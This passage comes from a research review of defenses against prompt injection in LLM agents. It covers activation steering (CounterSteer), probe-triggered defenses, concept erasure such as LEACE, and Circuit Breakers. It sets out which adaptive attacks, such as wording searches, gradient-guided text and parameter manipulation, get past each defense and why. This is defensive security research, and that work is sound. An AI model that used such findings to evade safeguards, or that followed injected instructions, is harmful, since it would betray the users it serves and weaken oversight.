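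2. **A candidate direction.** He computes the difference in means at each layer. He ranks the candidates by whether separate parts of the data give similar vectors, and by whether each vector still separates followed from resisted injections at a level of claimed authority that he left out of the fit.
3. **A causal test in both directions.** Subtracting the vector must make the model follow fewer injections, and adding it must make the model follow more. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding it raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8%.
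4. **A check that the model still acts.** If the undefended model sometimes takes no action on harmless inputs, the defended model must not do so more often.
5. **A fixed edit.** He refits the chosen vector on the full set of episodes, then applies it at the same strength to every token of every tool result.

Four of the five models passed the causal test in both directions. The fifth, Gemma-4-31B, already followed every injection in the test, so adding the vector couldn't make it follow more.

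The edit replaces a token's activation vector h with:

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd̂) / ‖h − ασd̂‖

- h is the residual stream at one tool-result token, as it leaves one of the chosen layers.
- d̂ is the fitted direction at that layer.
- σ is the standard deviation of the fitting data along d̂, which puts the edit on a scale that suits the layer.
- α is the strength, or dose, in units of σ.

The rest of the formula restores the vector's original length. For example, if h were (3, 4), its length would be 5. If d̂ pointed along the first coordinate, subtracting 3 units along d̂ would give (0, 4), which has a length of 4, and rescaling would give (0, 5). The edit changes the vector's direction but not its length, so the next layer receives an input of normal size.

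On gpt-oss-20b, the edit acts at layers 12, 16 and 20 with a dose of about 8σ, and the vector also includes a small share of a direction that separates user text from tool text. The edit applies only while the model reads tool results, but the tokens it writes afterward draw on the edited activations through attention. The surrounding software has to mark where each tool result begins and ends. If a user pastes text from a poisoned web page into a message, that text is not edited.

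CounterSteer has no alarm threshold for an attacker to stay under, but it shifts activations by a fixed amount. An injection can get through if that shift is too small to stop the model from following it, or if the model follows it through a mechanism that doesn't depend on d̂.

Some of the protection could also come from disturbing the activations in any direction. In one set of tests, attack success was 2.6% with the fitted vector and 19.1% with a random vector of matched size. Russinovich tried only a few random vectors, and his permutation test found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.125). The causal test is better evidence that the direction matters, because adding the vector made attacks more successful and adding random vectors never did.

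### Three classes of injection

Russinovich sorts injections by what leads the model to follow them, because that affects which defense can work.

| Class | What the attacker achieves | Where the decision to follow arises | Effect of CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool hijack | The agent calls a tool the attacker chose | In the retrieved text, as the model reads it | Prevents most attacks |
| Parameter manipulation | The agent makes the right call with the attacker's value in it | In the model's own reasoning, by the time it writes that value | Reduces attacks but leaves a large gap |
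| Delegated authority | The agent obeys retrieved instructions because the user told it to | In the user's request | None intended |

Delegated authority explains the 14 attacks that got past CounterSteer on AgentDojo with gpt-oss-20b. All 14 were among the 36 test cases, out of 180, in which the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document or message. CounterSteer stopped every attack in the 141 other cases that gave a result. Without the defense, 39% of such attacks succeeded.

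Russinovich came up with this division after looking at the failures, which makes it less convincing than a prediction would be. But he assigns each case using only the user's request, without looking at whether the attack succeeded, and he uses the same rule for every defense he compares.

### Defenses that intervene only when a probe fires

Three related defenses use a probe to decide when to act. They leave most harmless emails alone but do nothing against an injection that the probe misses.

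Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, defend models that take images, video and audio. A probe in the early layers checks for an injected instruction. If it finds one, ARGUS steers the middle layers while the model writes its answer, and a final probe replaces the answer with a refusal if the model still seems to be following the injection. The steering direction is a mixture of several probes' weight vectors, which Lu and colleagues adjust to preserve correct answers to the user. After the first token, ARGUS pushes each activation only as far as it needs to:

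strength = max(0, (w · a + b + τ) / ‖w‖²)

Here a is the current activation, and w and b are the weights and constant of a probe whose score rises as the model follows the injection. The safety margin τ sets how far past the probe's boundary steering should move the activation. If the activation is already beyond that point, the steering strength is zero.

On images, ARGUS lowered the share of injected tasks that the model carried out correctly from 25.1% to 0.1%. Without the final probe the figure was 4.3%, so steering accounted for most of the drop. Lu and colleagues assume an attacker who can't see the model's weights, and all their test injections follow one pattern. Their results therefore don't show how well ARGUS would work against someone trying to evade its probes.

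Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ICON*, work with attention. They start from the observation that a successful injection makes the model concentrate its attention on a few injected tokens. For each attention head and each token the model writes, they calculate how evenly the head spreads its attention:

E = −(1 / log N) Σ aⱼ log aⱼ

N is the number of tokens in the input, and aⱼ is the share of attention on token j. E is 1 when attention is spread evenly and 0 when it all goes to one token. A probe checks for unusually low or unstable values of E. When the probe flags an input, ICON reduces attention to the suspicious tokens and increases attention to the user's task, so the agent can continue instead of stopping.

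Wang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.4% against ICON. The attacker they consider may know something about the agent's task but can't access the model's internals. To train the probe, they had a language model repeatedly rewrite injections until they looked harmless but still hijacked the agent. They call these attacks adaptive, and training on them probably made ICON stronger. But the rewriting happened before ICON was finished, so it doesn't show what an attacker could do by revising injections against the finished defense.

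*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents AGRI, a defense that uses activations only for detection. A linear probe reads the residual stream just before the agent starts each turn. If the probe's score passes a threshold, AGRI inserts a short passage warning about injections at the start of the model's reasoning, and keeps doing so for the next three turns. On hard AgentDojo tasks, attack success fell from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 44.0% to 7.0% on gpt-oss-20b.

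Dong and colleagues also tested their probes on adaptive attacks. A language model rewrote each poisoned tool result and kept the versions that compromised the agent. The probes still separated attacked from clean inputs almost perfectly, with a ROC AUC of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. But the rewrites were meant to make the agent obey, not to evade the probes. The test also measured only detection, so it doesn't show how often AGRI as a whole would have stopped these attacks.

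The test did show that a model can obey an injection even when its activations clearly reveal one. Dong and colleagues call this the "knowledge–action gap", and AGRI is meant to close it with a warning that prompts the model to reason about the danger. Russinovich found that in his own version of AGRI, the probe often fired and the warning appeared, but the model still carried out the attack.

According to Russinovich, none of these three defenses had been tested on agents against an attacker who knew the defense. He ran several such tests on CounterSteer.

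### What attackers achieved at each level of access

CounterSteer reduced the success rates of AgentDojo's standard attacks, which don't adapt, from 10–49%, depending on the model, to 0.6–7.9%. The table shows the main tests with stronger attacks, all on gpt-oss-20b.

| What the attacker had | Attack and goal | Successes without CounterSteer | Successes with CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved attacks only | Replayed contest emails, to send the attacker's message | 128 of 2,052 | 0 of 2,052 |
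| The agent's outputs | Search over wordings, for a tool hijack | Not tested | 3 of 18 |
| The agent's outputs | Search over wordings, for parameter manipulation | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| The weights and a rebuilt vector | Gradient-guided text, for a tool hijack | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| The weights and the exact vector | Gradient-guided text, for a tool hijack | 22 of 52 | 2 of 52 |

An attacker can closely approximate CounterSteer's vector without a leak by rerunning Russinovich's published recipe on the public weights. When he did this, he got a vector with a cosine similarity of about 0.975 to the original, where 1 means an identical direction. The recipe picks the same samples each time, which helps explain the close match. When he added 12 samples to the original 24, the similarity fell to about 0.9. He didn't test attacks built with that vector.

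He then gave the attacker the exact steering vector and dose, along with gradients through the defended model. The attack succeeded in 2 of 52 cases (3.8%, 95% interval 1.1% to 13%). One of the two successful texts worked only when CounterSteer was switched on, which suggests that the search had found a weakness specific to the steered model. An earlier, weaker attack had failed in all 16 cases, but that would happen about half the time if the true success rate were 3.8%, so the two results are consistent.

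These results show that knowing the vector doesn't let an attacker easily get past the defense, at least with gradient-guided text. They are weaker evidence about other attacks. On the undefended model, the injections succeeded in 26 of 52 cases on their own and in 22 with the optimized text added. The search had optimized that text for the steered model, so some drop is unsurprising. But Nasr and colleagues consider gradient searches over text unreliable in general, and this one may have missed attacks that would work.

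The black-box attacker could see only what the agent did, and tried 24 wordings on each sample. For tool hijacks, 0.7% of tries succeeded, and at least one try succeeded on 3 of the 18 samples. For parameter manipulation, 30.3% of tries succeeded, and at least one succeeded on 13 of the 18. With so few samples, the 95% intervals for the share of samples with at least one success are wide, from 5.8% to 39% for tool hijacks and from 49% to 88% for parameter manipulation.

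If every try on a sample were independent, the chance of at least one success in 24 would be:

- Tool hijack: 1 − (1 − 0.007)²⁴ ≈ 15%
- Parameter manipulation: 1 − (1 − 0.303)²⁴ ≈ 99.98%

The first figure is close to the observed 3 of 18, or 17%. But only about three of the 432 tries succeeded, so this agreement is weak evidence about whether the tries were independent.

The second figure is clearly wrong. It implies that the search would succeed on practically every sample, but all 24 wordings failed on 5 of the 18. Tries on the same sample must therefore tend to succeed or fail together. On the other 13 samples, an average of 42% of wordings worked, so an attacker would usually need only a few tries. On the five where every wording failed, many more wordings of the same kind might fail too.

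A stricter definition of success, which requires the attacker's exact content to appear in the call, makes CounterSteer look much better but is less useful here. By this definition, the attack succeeded on only 1 of the 18 parameter-manipulation samples with CounterSteer, but on only 3 of the 18 with no defense.

Russinovich replayed the 2,018 different texts that had fully succeeded in *LLMail-Inject*, some of them in more than one scenario, for a total of 2,052 attempts. None succeeded with CounterSteer. But participants had written these emails for other models, and only 128 attempts (6%) worked on gpt-oss-20b without the defense, so only those 128 test it. With no successes in 128 attempts, the 95% interval for the true success rate extends to about 2.9%, compared with 0.2% if all 2,052 are counted. On Qwen3-30B, CounterSteer also stopped all 117 replayed attacks that worked without it.

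The contest's prompt also contained warnings against injections, and Russinovich kept them in the replay. When he removed them from a sample of 256 attempts on the undefended model, the success rate rose to 25%. CounterSteer therefore faced only the attacks that the warnings had failed to stop. At least 90% of these imitated the formatting of a conversation to pass as something other than tool output, which is the confusion CounterSteer's vector is meant to counteract. The zero result is good evidence that CounterSteer stops that kind of attack, but weaker evidence that it stops others.

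### What the tests left out

Russinovich designed CounterSteer and ran all of these tests. He has released his attack code and the results for each sample, so others can check and extend the work. But Tramèr and colleagues broke image defenses, most of which the designers had also tested adaptively. An attack by an independent team would be more convincing than further tests by the designer.

The adaptive tests also did not include Gemma-4-31B or GLM-4.5-Air, although Gemma had one of the best results against non-adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-30B, gradient attacks that used the exact steering vector never succeeded, but the search was still making progress on most samples when it ran out of time. The test used only 16 samples, so the true success rate could be as high as about 21%. Russinovich calls this result inconclusive.

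He says the same of gradient attacks aimed at parameter manipulation on gpt-oss-20b. The optimized text added no successes beyond those from the plain injections. However, one version of the attack pushed the model toward a way of complying that none of 306 real compromises had followed, and the search for the other version mostly failed to converge. The wording search succeeded on 13 of 18 samples of the same kind, so the gradient attacks probably failed more because of their own weaknesses than because of the defense.

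The wording search and the gradient attacks also used development samples, which Russinovich had while choosing settings. Results on such samples can mislead, as one of his examples shows. An alternative version of CounterSteer halved the success rate of parameter manipulation in web pages on the development samples, from 12.6% to 6.3%. On new samples, the success rate was 16.7% with the alternative and 4.2% with the original, and he rejected the alternative.

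No live red team attacked CounterSteer, and the people who wrote the replayed emails never saw it. The wordings in the black-box search resembled those used to fit the vector, so the search is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. Russinovich did run AutoDojo, an automated attacker that rewrites injections against the live agent, but only for six rounds. He says he hasn't tested, among other attacks, longer searches or text written to be less affected by the edit. The edit doesn't touch the model's own writing, and a separate test of injections that pass through that writing was too small to settle whether they get around CounterSteer.

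### Why parameter manipulation survives

CounterSteer edits the retrieved text as the model reads it. This can work only if something in the text's activations at that point determines whether the model will obey. Russinovich found no such signal for parameter manipulation. Linear probes on the injected text had a ROC AUC of 0.527, barely better than chance, for predicting whether the model would comply. Probes on the tokens between the injection and the start of the model's answer did no better, at 0.447 to 0.526. The AUC rose to between 0.824 and 0.903 only when the model was writing the manipulated argument.

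In its written reasoning, the model quotes the injected sentence, then adopts the attacker's value as if it were a fact it had found. The value typically appears about 1,300 characters into the output. By then, the model has repeated the instruction in its own text, where the edit doesn't apply.

This also fits the difference between forceful and mild wording. Agents need details such as addresses and dates from retrieved text to do their jobs, so a false detail needn't look like a command. CounterSteer reduced the success of parameter manipulation by 65% to 79% when the injection claimed authority, but by only 34% when it was a bare instruction. Russinovich had fitted the vector to authoritative wording, so it had less to act on in the milder cases.

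Russinovich added steering with a direction fitted at the argument, where the decision becomes readable, but this stopped few additional attacks. The steering was applied to every token the model wrote, at the highest strength that left the model able to act. On 65 new samples, 4 attacks succeeded with the extra steering and 5 without it. The wording search succeeded on 11 of 18 samples, down from 13. The probe may be detecting a record of a decision the model has already made, in which case changing the record would not change the decision.

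Of the defenses Russinovich put through the same search, only SecAlign, which retrains the model on its answers, did much better, and it had trained on the same families of wording. He recommends combining CounterSteer with software that checks where each argument's value came from.

### Why a direction can reveal an attack without controlling it

Parameter manipulation is one of several cases in which a direction shows what a model is doing but can't be used to change it. In another case, Russinovich's direction separated attacks cleanly, but steering along it didn't stop them. Their success rate was 29.9% with steering and 30.3% without. He thinks the direction encodes the outcome of the model's decision, not its cause.

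*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a direction in a model's activations distinguishes commands to follow from commands that are just data to process, and whether editing the activations along that direction changes what the model does.

To test whether probes could read a command's role from activations, the researchers put the same commands in both roles, with and without quotation marks. In the strictest test, quotation marks appeared with one role in the training data and with the other in the test data, so a probe that relied on them would fail. The probes still had a ROC AUC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that used only features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.508.

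To test control, they used pairs of prompts for Qwen-2.5-7B, one of which called for a weather tool and the other for a calculator. They ran both and copied part of one run's activations into the other:

h′ = h + d̂ (d̂ · (h_other − h))

The edit sets h's component along the role direction d̂ to its value in the other run and leaves the rest of h unchanged. At layers 8, 12 and 16 of 28, the edit never changed which tool the model chose. At layer 18 it changed the choice in 82% of cases, and at layer 22 in 98%. Copying everything except that component changed the choice in at most 7% of cases at these layers. In a separate and easier test, a probe already distinguished the two roles perfectly at layer 4.

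The model's activations therefore reveal a command's role many layers before an edit along the role direction affects which tool the model chooses. The experiment shows where that choice is sensitive to the direction. But the paired prompts differed in the tool they needed, not in whose instruction they contained, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model uses the direction to decide whom to obey.

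Results on real attacks suggest that steering may not stop an attacker. Yu and colleagues ran 240 attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B in AgentDojo's simulated Slack, a workplace chat app, and 34.6% succeeded without steering. With steering along the role direction, 33.8% succeeded, about the same as the 34.2% with a random direction. Steering along a direction fitted to the difference between runs where the model was hijacked and runs where it resisted, in the same Slack environment, reduced the rate to 21.2%. This supports Russinovich's choice to fit his vector to the model's behavior and to test its effect before using it.

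A steering direction that works in one setting may not work in others. A direction fitted to Slack attacks barely affected those in AgentDojo's office environment, where 30.5% succeeded with it and 31.2% without. Directions fitted to tool outputs had little effect on attacks stored in an agent's memory, and directions fitted to memory had little effect on attacks in tool outputs. But CounterSteer's single vector for all tool results reduced attacks across several kinds of text it wasn't fitted to. Its broader training episodes may explain the difference, but the studies also used different models and edits.

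Removing more directions helped very little in Yu and colleagues' tests, even though following an injection can involve several of them. Lu and colleagues found at least two perpendicular directions that each separated the two behaviors with more than 95% accuracy. But when Yu and colleagues removed one direction, calculated slightly differently from the one above, 21.8% of Slack attacks still succeeded, and when they removed eight, 19.5% did.

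Where the edit was applied mattered more. In a set of 96 attack runs, 54.2% of attacks still succeeded when one token was edited at layer 24, and most of the successful attacks were in runs with three or more steps. Editing the whole tool output at the same layer reduced the rate to 32.3%. An instruction that stays in the input can apparently influence the model again at later steps, which is a reason to edit all of the retrieved text, as CounterSteer does.

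In a test of six tools, Yu and colleagues reduced the use of malicious arguments by 86%, from 88.2% to 12.4%, which seems to contradict CounterSteer's difficulty with parameter manipulation. But Russinovich also measured an 86% drop on gpt-oss-20b when the attacker tried one fixed wording per sample on web pages. The weakness became obvious only when the attacker could search over wordings, which Yu and colleagues did not allow.

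Steering with a fixed direction gave no protection against adaptive attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. The attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time without steering and 27.4% with it. The paper reporting this test gives little detail about the attacker, so it is hard to compare this result with CounterSteer's much better one on gpt-oss-20b. CounterSteer's better result could come from how it chooses its vector, from its editing of every tool-result token, or from weaker attacks. Running the same attackers against both defenses on the same model would help separate these explanations.

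## What does erasing a concept from activations guarantee against an attacker?

Concept erasure tries to remove the differences between tokens that reveal a concept, whereas CounterSteer shifts every token of a tool result equally. Some erasure methods have a mathematical guarantee, unlike the detectors and steering methods that researchers have tried on prompt injection.

Researchers developed these methods mainly for fairness and for studying how models work. For example, a company might want to stop a hiring model from using an applicant's gender, and nobody would be trying to defeat the eraser. A prompt injection attacker does try to defeat it, by getting later layers to recognize the instruction despite the edit, or to obey it because of some signal the edit doesn't remove, rather than by hiding the instruction from a detector.

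### Removing one direction

The simplest eraser removes a single direction by projection:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

Here h is an activation vector, d is a vector of length 1 along the direction, and h · d measures how far h extends along d. After the edit, h′ · d is always zero. If d points along the first coordinate, both (3, 4) and (−7, 4) become (0, 4). Steering by −3 units would turn them into (0, 4) and (−10, 4), which are as far apart as before. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes directional ablation, a version for language models that makes this edit at every token and layer.

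Projection removes the whole component along the concept's direction, however large it is, so it avoids a theoretical weakness of CounterSteer's fixed-size edit. When Russinovich made the activations of injected tokens 25% larger relative to that edit, parameter manipulation in web pages started working again. Real text could enlarge the activations by only about 1%, so this isn't a practical attack on CounterSteer.

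Setting an activation coordinate to the same value at every token can do more harm than shifting it by the same amount at every token. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) compares the two edits in a different setting, suppressing step-by-step reasoning in models trained to answer without it. Fixing the coordinate removed fewer signs of reasoning than subtracting a constant, and it produced more broken, repetitive text. The researchers attribute this to the loss of normal variation between tokens.

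### Removing a concept spread over many directions

A concept can leave traces along many directions, so a new classifier may still find it after one projection. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to deal with this:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero.
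3. Train a new classifier on the result and project again, until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

For a yes-or-no concept, each round removes one dimension, perpendicular to all those removed before.

Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to try to remove gender associations from word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A different nonlinear classifier did no better than chance on the same vectors. A defender who sees one nonlinear classifier fail therefore can't conclude that the information is gone.

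They also compared directions INLP had learned with directions people had chosen, such as the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". Removing ten learned directions reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten chosen ones left it at 80.7%. People had overlooked many of the ways the vectors encoded gender.

INLP removes more than it needs to, however. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, which removes the direction of the difference between the two classes' averages, protected about as well against linear classifiers as 35 rounds of INLP. If Δ is that difference and d is the unit vector along it, the projection turns Δ into Δ − (Δ · d)d = 0, so the two classes end up with the same average. INLP needs more rounds to make the averages equal because it removes the directions of classifier weights, which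 usually differ from the direction of Δ.

### LEACE and its guarantee

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that equal averages are exactly what protection against linear classifiers requires. They then worked out the smallest edit that makes the averages equal, and named it least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE. Its formula is:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

- μ is the average activation over all the data.
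- W is a whitening matrix. It transforms the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. Written out, W = (Σ^½)⁺, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations.
- P is a projection that keeps only the whitened directions in which the activations vary together with the concept's label.
- W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which undoes the whitening.

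LEACE centers the activation, whitens it, picks out the part correlated with the concept, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. With two classes and an invertible Σ, the formula simplifies to:

h′ = h − Δ · [Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)] / [Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ]

The fraction estimates how strongly h expresses the concept, measured along Σ⁻¹Δ, the same direction that a linear classifier fitted by least squares uses. LEACE then moves h along Δ by that amount. Using separate directions to measure and edit the concept lets it avoid disturbing correlated information more than necessary. Replacing Σ⁻¹ with the identity matrix and setting μ to zero gives back the simple projection.

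When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from one layer of BERT, an older language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still partly detect parts of speech afterward.

LEACE guarantees that, on the distribution used to fit it, no linear predictor of the concept has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss. Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. With a convex loss, replacing a class's varied predictions with their average never increases the expected loss. For a linear predictor, that average equals the prediction for the class's average activation. LEACE makes the average activation the same for every class, so the averaged prediction is a constant that does at least as well as the original predictor.

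### An example where the guarantee holds and the concept remains

Suppose the activation is a single number, x. Class A contains the points −1 and +1, class B contains −3 and +3, and all four are equally common. Both classes average zero, so x is uncorrelated with the class and LEACE leaves every point where it is.

Now label class A as 0 and class B as 1, and try to predict the label with wx + b. The average squared error is:

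0.25 + (b − 0.5)² + 5w²

This is lowest when w = 0 and b = 0.5, so the best linear predictor ignores x and always answers 0.5. But x² separates the classes perfectly, since it is 1 for everything in class A and 9 for everything in class B. A neural network can separate them without computing a square, because two neurons are enough to compute the absolute value of x, which is 1 for class A and 3 for class B.

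Even a linear rule can beat guessing here. Assigning every point above +2 to class B gets three of the four points right, while a constant guess gets two. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only convex losses and the number of mistakes is not a convex loss. But "no linear classifier can detect the concept" is a slightly stronger claim than Belrose and colleagues proved.

### What the guarantee leaves open to an attacker

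The guarantee depends on averages over the fitting data, but an attacker can send atypical data. If every new member of class B is at +3 and none is at −3, the averages no longer match, and the rule with a cutoff at +2 separates the classes perfectly even though the eraser hasn't changed. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) note that LEACE's guarantee doesn't automatically extend even to ordinary data that the eraser hasn't seen. Ravfogel and colleagues assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, and an attacker can deliberately break that assumption by writing new kinds of injection.

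Projecting out a direction d guarantees that h′ · d is zero for every input, even if the attacker knows d exactly. With two classes, LEACE similarly fixes the coordinate it measures at its average value. But each method controls only one coordinate out of thousands, at the layer where the edit happens. The model may still be able to detect an instruction from the other coordinates, depending on the input, which the attacker chooses.

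Later layers can also rebuild the concept, because they compute nonlinear functions such as the absolute value in the example. Belrose and colleagues tried to limit this with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. An edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones, so they fit each eraser on activations already edited at the earlier layers. This removes the linear trace of the concept from each layer's input on the fitting data, but the nonlinear part of a layer can still use what remains.

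Erasers can target nonlinear classifiers too. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses a neural network's gradients to edit each vector. But an eraser fitted against one kind of nonlinear classifier may not stop another. Earlier researchers found this with kernel methods, a family of nonlinear techniques. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the data, unless the designer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could encode the concept the way a cipher encodes a message.

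Even completely erasing a readable concept might not change what the model does, since some readable directions don't control behavior. In BERT, linear probes read part-of-speech information best in the earlier layers, but erasing that information with LEACE hurt the model's predictions most at layer 11 of 12.

Erasure could still make attacks harder, even if it can't make them impossible. An attack that relied on the erased direction has to influence the model another way, and ordinary text may offer few other ways to do so.

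*The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) offers some support from jailbreaks. The attacker has white-box access and steers the model's activations directly to make it answer harmful requests. Retraining models with a step that compresses their internal representations into fewer dimensions made these attacks much less successful. However, one retrained version failed on many prompts unlike those in its training data, including math problems and requests for SQL queries. An attacker who injects a prompt through an email can't edit activations directly, so the experiment doesn't show how much harder this retraining would make prompt injection.

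### When erasure must damage useful information

An email agent has to know what an email asks for, even when it shouldn't obey. This ability is difficult to preserve with linear erasure. He et al. proved that if the concept and the agent's task are statistically associated, no edit can hide the concept both overall and within each task group while keeping the task linearly readable.

Suppose the concept is "contains an instruction the model might follow" and the task is to tell whether an email makes a request. Let m₁ be the average activation of emails that make a request and m₀ the average of those that don't. To hide the concept within each group, the emails with and without an instruction must have the same average there. Now let π₁ be the share of instruction-bearing emails that make a request, and π₀ the share among other emails. Over the whole mailbox, the averages for emails with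 and without an instruction then differ by:

(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀)

Hiding the concept overall requires this to be zero. Emails with instructions contain requests more often than other emails do, so π₁ and π₀ differ, and m₁ must equal m₀. No linear predictor can then identify which emails contain a request. The designer has to give up that information or leave the instruction partly readable among emails that contain requests. A model might still recover the information about requests from nonlinear patterns, but it could recover the instruction from them too.

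He and colleagues saw such leftovers in hospital chest X-rays. The concept was whether a patient had a chest tube, and the task was to diagnose a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a tube. After LEACE, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker using only the edited image data did worse at detecting tubes than someone who knew only each patient's diagnosis. They also warn against checking LEACE by fitting a linear probe to the same data used to fit LEACE, because the probe will perform at chance by construction, whatever would happen on new data.

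A proposed variant of LEACE equalizes the averages only within each task group. It restored most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier lost under LEACE, and it leaked about as much as LEACE within the groups. In the email example, the variant would preserve the fact that an email makes a request, along with whatever that fact reveals about instructions.

Ravfogel and colleagues had earlier found that erasing a concept lowers accuracy more when the concept is strongly associated with the label being predicted. They predicted whether tweets were happy or sad after erasing information about whether the writer used African American or Standard American English. Accuracy fell only from 76% to 75% when the happy and sad tweets were each split evenly between the dialects. It fell from 84% to 67% when one dialect supplied 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones.

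The damage also depends on how much a model relies on the concept. Erasing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies with LEACE reduced accuracy at predicting people's professions only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from every layer of larger language models did far more harm. The table shows how well some of those models predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better).

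| Model | No edit | Random directions removed | Parts of speech scrubbed with LEACE | Predicting from word frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

After scrubbing, Pythia 12B did worse than the baseline in the last column, which uses only how common each token is. Removing the same number of random directions made almost no difference, so the damage came from losing the scrubbed information or information correlated with it.

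Erasing "this is an instruction" might harm a language model's performance much less than erasing parts of speech, which it relies on more than most concepts. But an assistant also needs the concept of an instruction to follow its user. A defender could limit the edit to tool results, as CounterSteer does, and the main concern would then be how well the agent still understands tool results such as emails.

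### No adaptive test against prompt injection

No published work appears to test concept erasure against a prompt injection attacker who adapts to the defense. Russinovich's review of related work includes no defense of this kind. We therefore don't know how well erasure would hold up, and we can't determine this from its record in fairness research.

In the closest result on prompt injection, Yu and colleagues removed up to eight directions from the activations. This stopped only some of the attacks, even though none of them adapted to the defense.

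*Erase the Injected Region* (2026) proposes a defense with a similar name, ERASE, which trains a model to answer as if the injected part of the input had been deleted. It doesn't remove a concept from the activations. The attack success rate was close to zero in the paper's tests, but these did not include adaptive attacks. The training method also assumes that the injected part can be separated from the rest of the input, which is harder when an attacker mixes an instruction into useful text.

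A fair test of erasure would have to measure how often attacks succeed end to end, because an eraser doesn't flag attacks and so there is no detector to evade. The attacker would need to know the eraser and write new injections after the defender had fitted it. Researchers would also need to compare erasure with removing the same number of random directions, since disturbing the activations can stop some attacks by itself.

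### Recovering concepts erased from image generators

Researchers have attacked concept erasure much more often in image generators. *AEGIS* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 edited to stop producing nudity. The version edited with ESD, a well-known method, still produced nudity for 20% of the test prompts. An attack that optimized the prompts against that version raised the figure to 76%.

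Li and colleagues found that erasing the word "nudity" also affected the related word "naked" but had little effect on more distant words such as "erotic". An attacker can use what remains of the wider concept. The researchers designed a method that chooses its erasure target to cover more of these related words. Combined with adversarial training, it reduced the attack's success rate to 6%. This suggests that better erasure can make attacks harder, though the researchers note that earlier defenses often made unrelated images worse.

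Fixed sets of test prompts can miss such failures. In *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a group of AI agents that propose ways to bring back an erased concept, try them on the edited model and revise them. The agents found 4.3% more failures than the best earlier automated method and were effective across six erasure methods and two image generators.

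These results are only indirect evidence about erasing concepts from a language model's activations. Most of the image methods change the model's weights through further training, so they are closer to unlearning by representation training than to LEACE, and they have no guarantee like LEACE's. The attackers also have different tasks. A user who wants a forbidden picture only has to find a description that still produces it, while someone sending a malicious email has to make the model treat the email as a command. To stop the email attack, the defense has to erase the concept of the text's authority, not its subject.

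## Does training a model's internal representations hold up better?

Steering and erasure don't change a model's weights, so its later layers keep any other ways they had of recognizing an instruction. Representation training updates the weights using a loss computed on the activations. An attacker then has no probe to evade or fixed edit to bypass, but can still look for inputs that the training didn't cover.

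### How Circuit Breakers work

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind, mainly to stop jailbreaks. It is by Zou, Phan and colleagues, a different team from the one behind PIShield. They reasoned that users can disguise a harmful request in endless ways, but the model's internal states while it writes the harmful answer don't depend on the disguise. Training the model to disrupt those states would therefore spare the defender from having to anticipate each new attack.

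Training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, and the other contains ordinary conversations and refusals. A frozen copy of the original model and the model in training both process each text, and two losses compare their activations:

L_reroute = max(0, cos(h_original, h_new)), on harmful text

L_retain = ‖h_original − h_new‖, on ordinary text

Here h_original and h_new are the two models' activations at the same layer. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If h_original is (3, 4), a new activation of (4, 3) gives a rerouting loss of 0.96, while (−4, 3) gives zero. Turning the activation further away doesn't lower the loss, because the formula treats every negative cosine as zero. The retain loss is the distance between the two activations on ordinary text, so minimizing it keeps the model's processing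 of that text close to what it was. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with equal weight on both losses.

When the trained model starts on a harmful answer, its activations move away from the states that would continue that answer, and the text usually becomes incoherent. Zou and colleagues tested this training on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The share of requests that got a harmful answer fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B, averaged over nine kinds of attack and a test with no attack. Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1%.

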